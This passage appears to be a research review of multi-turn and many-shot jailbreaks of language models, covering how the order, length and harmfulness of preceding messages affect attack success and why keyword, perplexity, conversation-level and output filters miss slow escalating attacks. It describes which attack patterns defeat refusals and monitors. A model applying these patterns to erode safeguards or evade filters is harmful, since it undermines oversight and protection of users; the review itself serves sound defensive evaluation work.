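The closest to a direct test is by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks with its own experiments. They asked models a series of preliminary questions, each with a label for how harmful it was, and then a harmful request from AdvBench. The preliminary questions either rose steadily in severity, came in random order or stayed mild throughout. The number of turns was the same each time. These were the success rates:

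| Target model | Rising severity | Random order | Mild throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 24% | 96% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 48% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 66% | 48% |

Rising severity had the highest success rate, or tied for it, on every model. But all the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 requests per test, so gaps of less than 15 to 20 points could be due to chance. By that measure, rising order clearly beat random order only on Llama 3 and the two Vicuna models. The rates also vary between tests. In another experiment in the same survey, where severity also rose by even steps, the success rate was 96% on ChatGLM instead of 74%, and 68% on Llama 3 instead of 82%.

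On the Vicuna models, mild questions alone worked as well as increasingly severe ones, so a gradual increase was not necessary. Random order did much worse than either, which suggests that a severe question at the wrong point can spoil the attack. An early refusal would explain this, because it stays in the conversation as an example of refusing. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found a matching pattern in attacks on models such as Qwen2.5-7B, where successful attacks, compared with failed ones, typically began with safe messages and moved to harmful ones later. The comparison is observational, so it can't show that the order caused the success.

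Li and colleagues also tested whether persistence alone explains escalation's success. Repeating a refused request with slight changes raised the success rate only from 12% to 18% on GPT-4o and from 34% to 37% on Llama 3, while Foot-in-the-Door, an escalating attack, reached 71% and 96%. A longer conversation is therefore not enough, though this comparison changes the content of the messages as well as their order. Zhang and colleagues found that Foot-in-the-Door's success rate depends heavily on the judge.

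The best evidence on demonstrations inside a prompt comes from Dai and Patel, who arranged 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations in five orders before a harmful question. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, lower when the two kinds alternated or were shuffled randomly, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. The gap in compliance between harmful-last and harmful-first was about 35 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. The order made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B. An evaluator who tests only one order could therefore seriously underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

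Dai and Patel explain the pattern by recency, meaning that the demonstrations nearest the question have the most influence. Two results support this explanation over a gradual build-up. Harmful demonstrations had about the same effect at the start as in the middle, so it seemed to matter only whether they were at the end. And when three quarters of the demonstrations were harmful, alternating them with the others worked slightly better on Gemma than putting them last (72.5% compared with 68.3%).

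*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) also found that putting harmful examples first worked least well on GPT-5.4, with a success rate of 6%, compared with 38% to 76% for three other orders.

When all the demonstrations are harmful, order seems to matter much less. *PANDAS* (2025) reports a preliminary test on Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B that reshuffled the demonstrations in 30 successful many-shot prompts. Most of these prompts still worked, and prompts that had originally failed still failed when reshuffled. Random order is therefore a reasonable choice for measuring ordinary many-shot attacks, but the test doesn't show whether order matters in prompts that mix mild and severe examples.

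Recency could also explain some of the advantage of rising severity. In an invented model, each message contributes its severity, from 1 to 4, and the contribution halves with each step back from the final request. Four messages in rising order then contribute 4 + 3/2 + 2/4 + 1/8, or about 6.1, compared with 3.3 in falling order and an average of 4.7 in random order. Rising order scores highest even though the model gives no extra weight to small steps. If the most severe message stays last and the other three are reversed, the total is still 5.4.

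To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to take a fixed set of messages or demonstrations with many levels of severity, keep the most harmful one last and shuffle the rest. Success should fall sharply if small steps matter in themselves, but only a little if recency is the main cause. None of these studies did this. Li and colleagues' random order could change the last question along with the rest, and Dai and Patel had only two levels of severity. So there is good evidence that order affects success, but no direct evidence that a gradual increase inside a single prompt works better than the same examples shuffled with the most harmful one last.

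## Do the examples have to be harmful? Two studies from 2025

Anil and colleagues suggested that many-shot jailbreaking is a form of in-context learning. If so, harmless examples shouldn't help an attacker, and meaningless text should be even less likely to help.

Two studies from 2025 concluded that long inputs weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the added text is harmless. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues compared harmful demonstrations with harmless ones, repeated ones and dummy text. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues combined harmful requests with long harmless documents.

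### Length or number of demonstrations?

Kim and colleagues ran most of their tests on three sizes of Qwen 2.5, two of Llama 3.1 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Every prompt had an opening instruction, then the examples or other text, then a harmful request. They used 50 requests, chosen because models refused them when asked directly. They repeated each test with five random orders of the examples and averaged the results.

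GPT-4o judged the answers and was right 96% of the time in a check on 500 of them. It was instructed to judge mainly whether the model had accepted or refused the request, so a "success" in this study means that the model complied, not necessarily that its answer was useful.

To separate length from number, the researchers built three sets of harmful demonstrations that each filled the 128,000 tokens: 128 long ones, 512 medium ones and 2,048 short ones. The success rates were:

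| Length of each demonstration | Qwen 2.5 7B, 128 demonstrations | Qwen 2.5 7B, full length | Llama 3.1 70B, 128 demonstrations | Llama 3.1 70B, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 tokens | 92% | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| About 250 tokens | 4% | 87% | 4% | 85% |
| About 64 tokens | 2% | 64% | 68% | 80% |

On Qwen, 128 demonstrations worked well only if they were long enough to fill the context window. Kim and colleagues concluded that length matters more than the number of demonstrations. The Llama results support this when the prompt fills the context window, but not when it is shorter. At about 8,000 tokens, 128 short demonstrations succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 2% for 32 medium ones and 6% for 8 long ones.

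The success rate did not rise steadily with length either. On Llama 3.1 70B, it was 49% with two medium demonstrations, 0% with 16 and 85% with 512. Kim and colleagues describe an early peak at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, then a decline, then a rebound near the maximum length. But the rebound was large only in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With 512 harmful demonstrations, the success rate reached 14% and 4% on the two larger Qwen models and stayed at 0% on the two smaller Llama models.

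### Harmless examples and dummy text

The researchers then replaced the harmful demonstrations with other material. The dummy text was "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin-like filler that designers use, and the essays were ordinary published prose. The table gives success rates at two lengths:

| Text before the request | Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 70B, 8,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 70B, 128,000 tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B, 128,000 tokens |
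|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful demonstrations | 0% | 2% | 85% | 87% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 2% | 2% | 68% | 50% |
| Varied harmless demonstrations | 6% | 45% | 33% | 71% |
| One harmful demonstration, repeated | 33% | 21% | 79% | 4% |
| One harmless demonstration, repeated | 36% | 68% | 85% | 8% |
| Dummy text as questions and answers | 28% | 47% | 76% | 10% |
| Dummy text as prose | 21% | 56% | 95% | 18% |
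| Essays | 44% | 91% | 15% | 68% |

Harmless and meaningless text often did as well as harmful demonstrations, and on the Llama models at 8,000 tokens it did better. Length doesn't seem to be the only factor, since success on Qwen at 128,000 tokens ranged from 4% to 87% in the table depending on the content. The results for repeated demonstrations also varied a lot between runs.

The topic of the harmful demonstrations made no consistent difference, though it sometimes had a large effect. At full length on Llama 3.1 70B, success ranged from 43% with demonstrations about discrimination to 100% with demonstrations about crime. Anthropic had found that a varied set of demonstrations worked better than a narrow one. Kim and colleagues suggest that their examples may have been less novel to the models because they came from public datasets, whereas Anthropic had generated its own.

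### The instruction at the start of the prompt

All the results so far come from prompts that opened with an instruction urging the model to drop its restrictions and comply. Kim and colleagues chose this instruction because it showed the three phases most clearly. They also tested a neutral one, which simply described a helpful chatbot, but only with harmful demonstrations. The table compares the two instructions, using the medium-length demonstrations:

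| Model | Neutral: highest rate, 0 to 128 demonstrations | Neutral: 512 demonstrations | Urging: highest rate, 0 to 128 demonstrations | Urging: 512 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2% | 92% | 21% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2% | 22% | 79% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2% | 4% | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 78% | 49% | 85% |

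With the neutral instruction, the early peak disappears and the models resist almost completely up to 128 demonstrations. The early peak therefore depends on the urging instruction, which is itself a jailbreak attempt. The late rise also appears with the neutral instruction, so it does not depend on the urging.

The tests with harmless text therefore show only that such text can help a jailbreak instruction succeed. On Llama 3.1 70B, for example, a single harmless demonstration raised the success rate from 3% to 83%. The tests don't show whether harmless text can jailbreak a model by itself, because the researchers didn't combine the harmless or dummy text with the neutral instruction.

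The harmful demonstrations were also easy to match, because they hardly worked at all on Llama 3.1 8B with either instruction. Other researchers, including Dai and Patel, had much more success with harmful demonstrations on this model. *PANDAS* reports a 42% success rate for an ordinary 128-shot attack with three tries at each request, which implies about 17% per try even if the tries were independent. The difference may come from the demonstrations, the prompt format or the judge.

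### What the base model did

Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. With this version, harmful demonstrations did work better than harmless ones, as the in-context learning account predicts. The instruction-tuned version was less vulnerable to harmful demonstrations but more vulnerable to harmless ones.

Meta trained Llama 3 against many-shot attacks, which may explain why the harmful demonstrations did so badly on the Llama models at 8,000 tokens. The model may have learned to treat a run of harmful examples as a sign of an attack, and harmless examples would not set off the same response. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the training also changed much else.

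In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily as Kim and colleagues added demonstrations, but the success rate stayed close to zero for most prompt lengths. A fall in negative log-likelihood alone therefore doesn't show that an attack is working.

### Two explanations

In the mixture version of the in-context learning account, each harmful demonstration raises the odds of harmful behaviour. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* adds that each harmless demonstration lowers those odds, so harmless demonstrations should make the model safer.

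Dai and Patel found results consistent with this in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, and they describe no instruction that urged compliance. By their fitted formula, adding 32 harmless demonstrations to a prompt with harmful ones roughly halves the odds of compliance in both models. In GPT-OSS-20B, harmless demonstrations raised the odds very slightly.

They also found that a model can copy the format of the demonstrations and still refuse. When every example answer began with the same neutral label, 87% of Llama's refusals began with it too. Gemma's refusals almost never did.

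The rival explanation is that long inputs weaken safety behaviour because models learned to refuse mostly from short prompts. A request after 100,000 tokens of other text looks unlike anything in that training. If so, the content of the preceding text would matter little, and a jailbreak's success should depend on how close the prompt is to the longest input the model can handle.

Each account explains some of the findings. In-context learning explains the base model's behavior and Dai and Patel's results. It also explains why varied harmful demonstrations worked better than repeated ones when Kim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety filters off, since repetition makes the prompt longer but adds little new evidence. At 512 demonstrations, the success rate was 31% with varied harmful examples, 3% with one harmless example repeated and 1% with one harmful example repeated.

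The long-input account explains the late rise better. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the neutral prompt succeeded 10% of the time with 256 demonstrations and 92% with 512, a far more sudden change than Anthropic's power law would suggest. The rise also came at about the same number of tokens whether the prompt held 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations. Dummy prose, which contains no example of compliance, raised the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B to 95% at full length, although the prompt also included the urging instruction.

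Neither account explains the early peak. One or two examples are too few to make an input long, and harmless examples should count as evidence for safe behaviour. The most likely cause is some interaction between the examples and the urging instruction, but the experiments don't show what that interaction is.

### Do long inputs weaken refusals in general?

Some evidence for the long-input account comes from tests with no jailbreak instruction. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models 1,543 risky instructions, first alone and then with a related document averaging about 5,400 words. All 16 models gave fewer safe answers with the document. The share of safe answers fell from 90% to 78% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 74% to 40% for GPT-4o and from 74% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B.

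Part of the fall comes from the scoring. A model given a document had to answer safely twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. If a model answers safely 74% of the time, two independent answers would both be safe 55% of the time, so the scoring can't explain all of Llama's fall. Lu and colleagues found that risk grew with the length of the input and was higher when the document was relevant to the request, so content also played a part.

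*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of up to 200,000 tokens of random padding on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

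Fewer refusals did not always mean more harm. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored close to zero even on harmless tasks, so it probably could not have completed harmful ones. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model has become less safe or has stopped working properly.

Safety training can also hold up in long inputs. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model. Both scored 100% for safety when the harmful request appeared directly in the input, and lower when the model had to piece it together from fragments. As safety improved, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

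### Harmful requests with long harmless documents

Shah and colleagues did not instruct the model to ignore safety rules, and so avoided the main weakness of the tests by Kim and colleagues. They combined each of 80 harmful requests from HarmBench with a long text on a related subject. A language model had written the texts in the style of encyclopaedia entries or teaching material, and they did not contain the answer. A classifier then checked whether the target model had carried out the request, which is a stricter test than checking only that it did not refuse.

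The success rate rose from 24% to 59% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 24% to 43% on Qwen 2.5 7B. On Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose from 23% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance with a sample of 80 requests. On Mistral 7B it fell slightly, from 58% to 55%, even though the model refused less often. Shah and colleagues think the long text made Mistral less able to complete the task.

These results show that harmful examples are not always necessary, at least for two small models. They also count against the simplest explanation based on input length, because irrelevant web-page code had a much smaller effect on Llama 3.1 8B than related text did. This is hard to reconcile with the dummy-text results on the same model, unless the urging instruction caused much of the success there.

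One possible mechanism is dilution, in which the harmful request becomes too small a share of the text to trigger a refusal. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested the effects of dilution and length separately in 15 safety classifiers. As the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, average detection of unsafe text fell from 76% to 25% when the added text was harmless, but only from 85% to 68% when it consisted of copies of the unsafe text. If chat models behave similarly, harmless padding should weaken refusals more than harmful padding, as it did on the Llama models at 8,000 tokens. But dilution alone would not explain why irrelevant text had so little effect in the study by Shah and colleagues.

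The position of the request also made a large difference. With 20,000 tokens of text, both small models carried out fewer harmful requests when the request came after the text than before it. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that applications place the user's request after any long document.

In a many-shot prompt the request always comes last, where the harmless text had less effect, so length alone is less likely to explain many-shot jailbreaking. The comparison between the two attacks also supports this for some models. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, many-shot prompts succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 29% for harmless text, so the harmful examples seem to have raised the success rate there. On Qwen, many-shot prompts did no better than a direct request, and on Mistral they did far worse, at 13%.

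### When more demonstrations stop helping

*PANDAS* presents a strengthened many-shot attack and tests it on open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With 64 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 74% of AdvBench requests and 64% of HarmBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B. With 128, the rates fell to 58% and 55%. The ordinary many-shot attack also peaked at 64 demonstrations, but its fall on AdvBench, from 45% to 42%, could be due to chance. For all these rates, an attack counted as successful if any of three tries worked.

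The researchers offer two explanations for the fall. Small models can accept long inputs but may use distant text less effectively than larger models. Developers may also have trained newer models against many-shot attacks of a particular length, which would make those attacks less successful but leave the models less protected at other lengths. An evaluator who tests only the longest prompt could then underestimate the risk.

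Their analysis of attention gives some support to the first explanation. In a 32-shot prompt, attention from successive demonstrations to earlier ones increased at first but levelled off after about 24 demonstrations. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, though, and success on Llama kept rising up to 64 demonstrations.

Long prompts also weakened several defences. On 50 AdvBench requests, SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the input, cut the ordinary attack's success rate to 0% at 8 demonstrations, but at 128 the rate was 42%, the same as with no defence. The rate was 44% with a safety reminder in the system prompt, and 46% to 48% with example refusals at the start of the prompt, depending on their wording.

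The results for Qwen 2.5 7B raise a doubt about the late rise that Kim and colleagues found on the same model. With 128 ordinary demonstrations, 35% of AdvBench requests got at least one answer with no refusal phrase, but only 11% got one that a safety classifier judged harmful. The *PANDAS* researchers read the answers and found that Qwen often wrote something harmless and loosely related to the request. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, which is better than a list of phrases, but their instructions to it also focused on refusal, so it may have counted some of these harmless answers as successes.

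### How accurate are the answers?

A harmful answer may also be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak gets it to answer. Judging real weapons instructions takes expertise, and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model to compare with. The researchers therefore used questions with known answers, mainly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, and made models refuse them through a system prompt or fine-tuning. As a third method, they reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse.

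They then tried eight jailbreaks and counted accuracy only among the questions that the model answered. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Only about 8% of the answers obtained by the rewording attack PAIR were correct, a tax of about 91%.

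Many-shot jailbreaking, with 50 to 200 demonstrations, largely preserved accuracy on both mathematics and biology. But when a system prompt told Llama 3.1 70B to refuse biology questions, the attack got an answer less than 20% of the time. Across the eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy, so the success rate is a poor indicator of answer quality. The loss of accuracy was no smaller in larger models.

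Individual many-shot answers could still be wrong. On one reworded problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a detailed solution after 100 demonstrations but made a mistake in an intermediate step and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

The tax may be low partly because many-shot jailbreaking leaves the question unchanged, while attacks like PAIR rewrite the text around it. The demonstrations also covered the forbidden topic, so they may have helped the model do the task as well as getting it to answer. Dummy text can't help with the task, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the answers that followed it were accurate.

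## Why filters miss the early messages

In addition to the model's own refusals, providers use filters, separate programs that read the text going into or out of the model and block what looks harmful. OpenAI's filters stopped every 256-shot prompt in the 2026 test on GPT-5.6 Sol. But an escalating conversation gives a filter much less to detect, because nothing in it is harmful until late and the user may never write anything harmful.

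### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a keyword list, which blocks any message containing a listed word or phrase. It takes little compute and is easy to check, but it doesn't account for meaning. A list that includes "poison" would block a parent who asks whether a houseplant is dangerous for a toddler if the parent uses that word. It would also let through any opening question that contains none of the listed terms.

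A perplexity check flags unnatural text. A language model reads a message of n tokens and computes

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens))

which is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it gives every token 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. Automated suffix attacks often produce gibberish with very high scores. The messages in an escalating conversation are ordinary prose, and when Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six defences on open-weight models, the perplexity check flagged none of 3,000 records. It also causes false alarms, because code, links and mathematics have naturally high perplexity, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out. An early version in *Baseline Defenses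 for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

A message-level classifier is a language model that developers train to label single messages as safe or harmful. It can recognise a harmful request in any wording, but an escalating attack starts with a harmless message. For example, an attacker might first ask why a common medicine is dangerous in large doses. The classifier correctly labels this question safe, because it might come from a nurse, a crime writer or a worried parent, and only very occasionally comes from an attacker.

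Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, on 149 successful Crescendo attacks and 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The classifier scored each user message separately, and the highest score became the score for the whole conversation. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations, it caught none of the attacks. Llama Guard can also read the model's answers, but this test withheld them, so the result applies to filters that see only the user's messages.

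### What blocking early would cost

A filter could still treat a slightly suspicious opening as weak evidence and add it up. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and that each message so far is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. By Bayes' rule, each message multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.5, so after n messages the odds are

(1/9,999) × 1.5ⁿ

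After 10 messages, the chance of an attack is still only about 0.6%. After 25, it is 72%.

To see what blocking would cost, take a million conversations, of which 100 are attacks, and suppose that 90 of the attacks fit this pattern. Ten such messages in a row are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as common among attackers as among honest users. They therefore occur in 90%/58, or about 1.6%, of honest conversations. A provider that blocks at that point stops 90 attacks and about 15,600 honest conversations. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths:

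| Messages before blocking | Chance that the conversation is an attack | Honest conversations blocked to stop 90 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.08% | 118,500 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 15,600 |
| 15 | 4% | 2,060 |
| 20 | 25% | 270 |
| 25 | 72% | 36 |

A filter is far more accurate when it waits for more messages. But most of the automated Crescendo attacks in 2024 needed fewer than five rounds, so a typical attack is over before the evidence is strong enough to justify blocking it.

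Test sets can hide this problem because attacks are much more common in them than in real use. The benchmark in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) has 5,856 attacks and 8,182 safe conversations. If a filter caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of safe conversations, about 98% of its alarms on this benchmark would be correct. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations were an attack, less than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The benchmark does include safe conversations written to resemble attacks in their length, changes of topic and rising complexity, which is useful because honest users who are learning a subject produce the same pattern.

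### Messages are not independent evidence

The table makes the filter look better than it is, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the messages are independent. That is, among attackers, and among honest users, one message gives no information about the next. Messages in a real conversation share a topic. A nurse who asks one question about overdoses will probably ask another, and the second question adds little new evidence. If 25 messages carry only as much evidence as 10 independent ones, the chance that the conversation is an attack is 0.6% instead of 72%. If every message only repeats the evidence in the first, the chance stays at 0.015% however long the conversation lasts.

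The ratio of 1.5 may also be too generous. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up evidence in much the same way as the invented case. After message i, its total is

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that message, and the monitor stops the conversation when G reaches a threshold. With a constant ratio of 1.5, each message adds 0.41, and the total passes 9.2, the point of even odds in the invented case, at message 23. In theory this rule detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that attack messages score above zero on average. The messages in the audit mostly didn't, and the monitor responded to only 12% of the successful jailbreaks.

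Sheta and colleagues found that GradSafe, a detector of unsafe requests, sometimes rated attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations. GradSafe pairs the user's text with an agreeing reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that reply would change the model's weights. Unsafe requests tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe measures how closely a new request's gradient matches them. When it scored one message at a time, it ranked a random human-written attack above a random WildChat conversation 81% of the time, but it did so for successful Crescendo attacks only 50% of the time, the same as guessing. When it read three messages together, the Crescendo figure fell to 31%, so it usually rated ordinary conversations as more suspicious than the attacks.

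### Giving the filter more of the conversation

Reading several messages together can make a filter less effective. Against the human-written attacks, GradSafe's score fell from 81% to 76% when it read three messages at a time, and to 74% when it read all the user's messages at once. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to harmless text diluting the signal, which also matters in attacks that use harmless filler. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, reading everything together worked best, but the score was only 59%.

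The choice of honest conversations for testing mattered even more. With windows of three, the detector looked nearly perfect (98%) when the honest conversations were short, tidy ones written by a language model about subjects like cooking and travel. A threshold that flagged 9% of these model-written conversations also flagged 91% of the WildChat conversations. Some WildChat users were attempting jailbreaks, so not all of these alarms were false, but a provider still could not have used that threshold.

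Another conversation-level design, in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), produced false alarms on 0% to 20% of about 1,000 real multi-turn chats. The rate depended on the version of the detector and on the test set used to choose its threshold. For one version, rewording the attacks in that test set raised the rate from 12% to 20%.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a system that updates a score after each exchange and ends the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. The score can combine an existing classifier's verdict with a measure of how unusual the text is compared with honest conversations. To set the threshold with a statistical guarantee, a developer collects n attack conversations and picks the least strict value that stops at least (n + 1)γ of them in time, where γ is the target share of attacks to stop. With 60 attacks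 and a target of 95%, the threshold must stop at least 58 of them.

The guarantee holds, on average, for new attacks that resemble the collected ones. When the researchers tested attack strategies missing from the calibration set, the system usually but not always met its target. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many honest conversations the system stops, since a filter that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. That number depends on how well the score separates honest conversations from attacks.

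### PsychoPass: the path of a conversation

The filters so far look for harmful content. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, asked instead whether the movement of a conversation could give early warning. Their system works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns every user message and every reply into a vector. One encoder counts words, and the other is a language model that represents meaning. Both are separate from the model under attack.
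2. The vectors v₁, v₂, …, v_N form a path, and the system measures its shape. Path length is the sum of the distances between neighbouring points, displacement is the distance from the first point to the last, and directness is displacement divided by length. Other measures record sudden jumps and long runs in one direction.
3. A simple classifier uses these measurements to predict whether the attack will succeed.

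In a two-dimensional example, a conversation that goes from (0, 0) through (3, 4) to (6, 8) has length 10, displacement 10 and directness 1. One that goes to (3, 4) and back to (0, 0) also has length 10, but its displacement and directness are 0.

Ozmen and Majumdar ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, and 69.6% succeeded. The first classifiers ranked a successful attack above a failed one 99% of the time, but they were in effect counting exchanges. Every failed attack ran to the limit of eight exchanges, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average.

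To remove this clue, the researchers dropped conversations with fewer than six exchanges and cut the rest to their first six. The ranking figure fell to between 65% and 70%. The classifiers detected 66% to 69% of the successful attacks, but only 29% to 32% of their alarms were correct. These figures imply that the classifiers also flagged 40% to 46% of the failed attacks.

An alarm was therefore about 1.4 to 1.7 times as likely for a successful attack as for a failed one. If honest conversations set off alarms as often as failed attacks did, an alarm would provide about as much evidence as a single message in the invented case. The study included no honest conversations, so nobody knows whether they would. It shows that the path is somewhat related to which attacks succeed, but not that it separates attackers from ordinary users.

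The first two exchanges only weakly predicted whether an attack would succeed. Using those exchanges alone, a PsychoPass classifier ranked successful attacks above failed ones 61% of the time. Llama Guard 4 performed at chance on the same excerpts. It flagged 4% of the successful attacks after two exchanges and 24% after six. These results cover only slow attacks. Judging by the conversation counts, about 640 of the 5,240 successful attacks lasted long enough to be included.

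### Why it helps to check the answer

An attacker can keep the goal out of every message they send, but the attack succeeds only if the model eventually writes something useful to them. An output filter checks the model's answers for that harmful content. One answer can also be much stronger evidence of an attack than many opening messages. If a passage of detailed weapons instructions is 100,000 times as likely in an attack as in an honest conversation, finding one raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 91%.

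Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem compared filters that read the model's answers with filters that decide before the model answers. They replayed human-written attacks against an ordinary model and against one with instructions to comply, and set each filter to refuse 5% of honest conversations. The table shows the share of attacks that each filter missed:

| Filter | Ordinary model, with answers | Ordinary model, prompts only | Compliant model, with answers | Compliant model, prompts only |
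|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 40.7% | 79.1% | 68.5% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 31.4% | 84.9% | 56.2% | 86.5% |
| WildGuard | 34.9% | 69.8% | 62.9% | 69.7% |
| Conf-Guard | 19.8% | 61.6% | 47.2% | 58.4% |

All four filters missed fewer attacks when they could read the model's answers, although the advantage was smaller with the compliant model. When a filter could read answers, a miss means that a harmful answer reached the user, but when it could read only prompts, a miss means that it let through the first malicious message. The percentages suggest that each test used fewer than 100 attacks, so small differences mean little.

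Including the answers did not always help. On automated attacks in which one Gemini model attacked another, Conf-Guard missed about 10% with answers and 11% without, while WildGuard missed 24% with answers and 12% without. Adding the earlier conversation also hurt Llama Guard 3, which missed 23% of these attacks when it judged each exchange alone and 61% when it also had the history.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

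*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model writes harmful and harmless examples based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what is not. The researchers then translate and reword these examples, combine them with known jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones, and train two classifiers on the resulting data. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that likelihood gets too high.

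The researchers offered payment to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version. None submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The methods that got partial results did not include many-shot jailbreaking. But this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

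A later version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut the success rate of a varied set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. It raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The extra refusals were more common for chemistry questions, so students and chemists would notice them more than other users.

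### Judging the answer in context

The output classifier in the 2025 system had no access to the question, so it could miss answers that look harmless alone but are harmful as replies to the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then judges the answer in context as the model writes it. This used 50% more computing than the earlier design, so they looked for ways to reduce the amount needed.

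One design puts a smaller classifier in front of the large one, using about a third of the compute. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes on the roughly 10% that look suspicious. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the pair uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. A false alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange to the large classifier, so the first stage can be much more sensitive than a filter that blocks exchanges.

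The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's own activations, which the model computes anyway. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines its score with that of the larger classifier. These are the results for the four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (2025-style system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries | Refusals in normal use |
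|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

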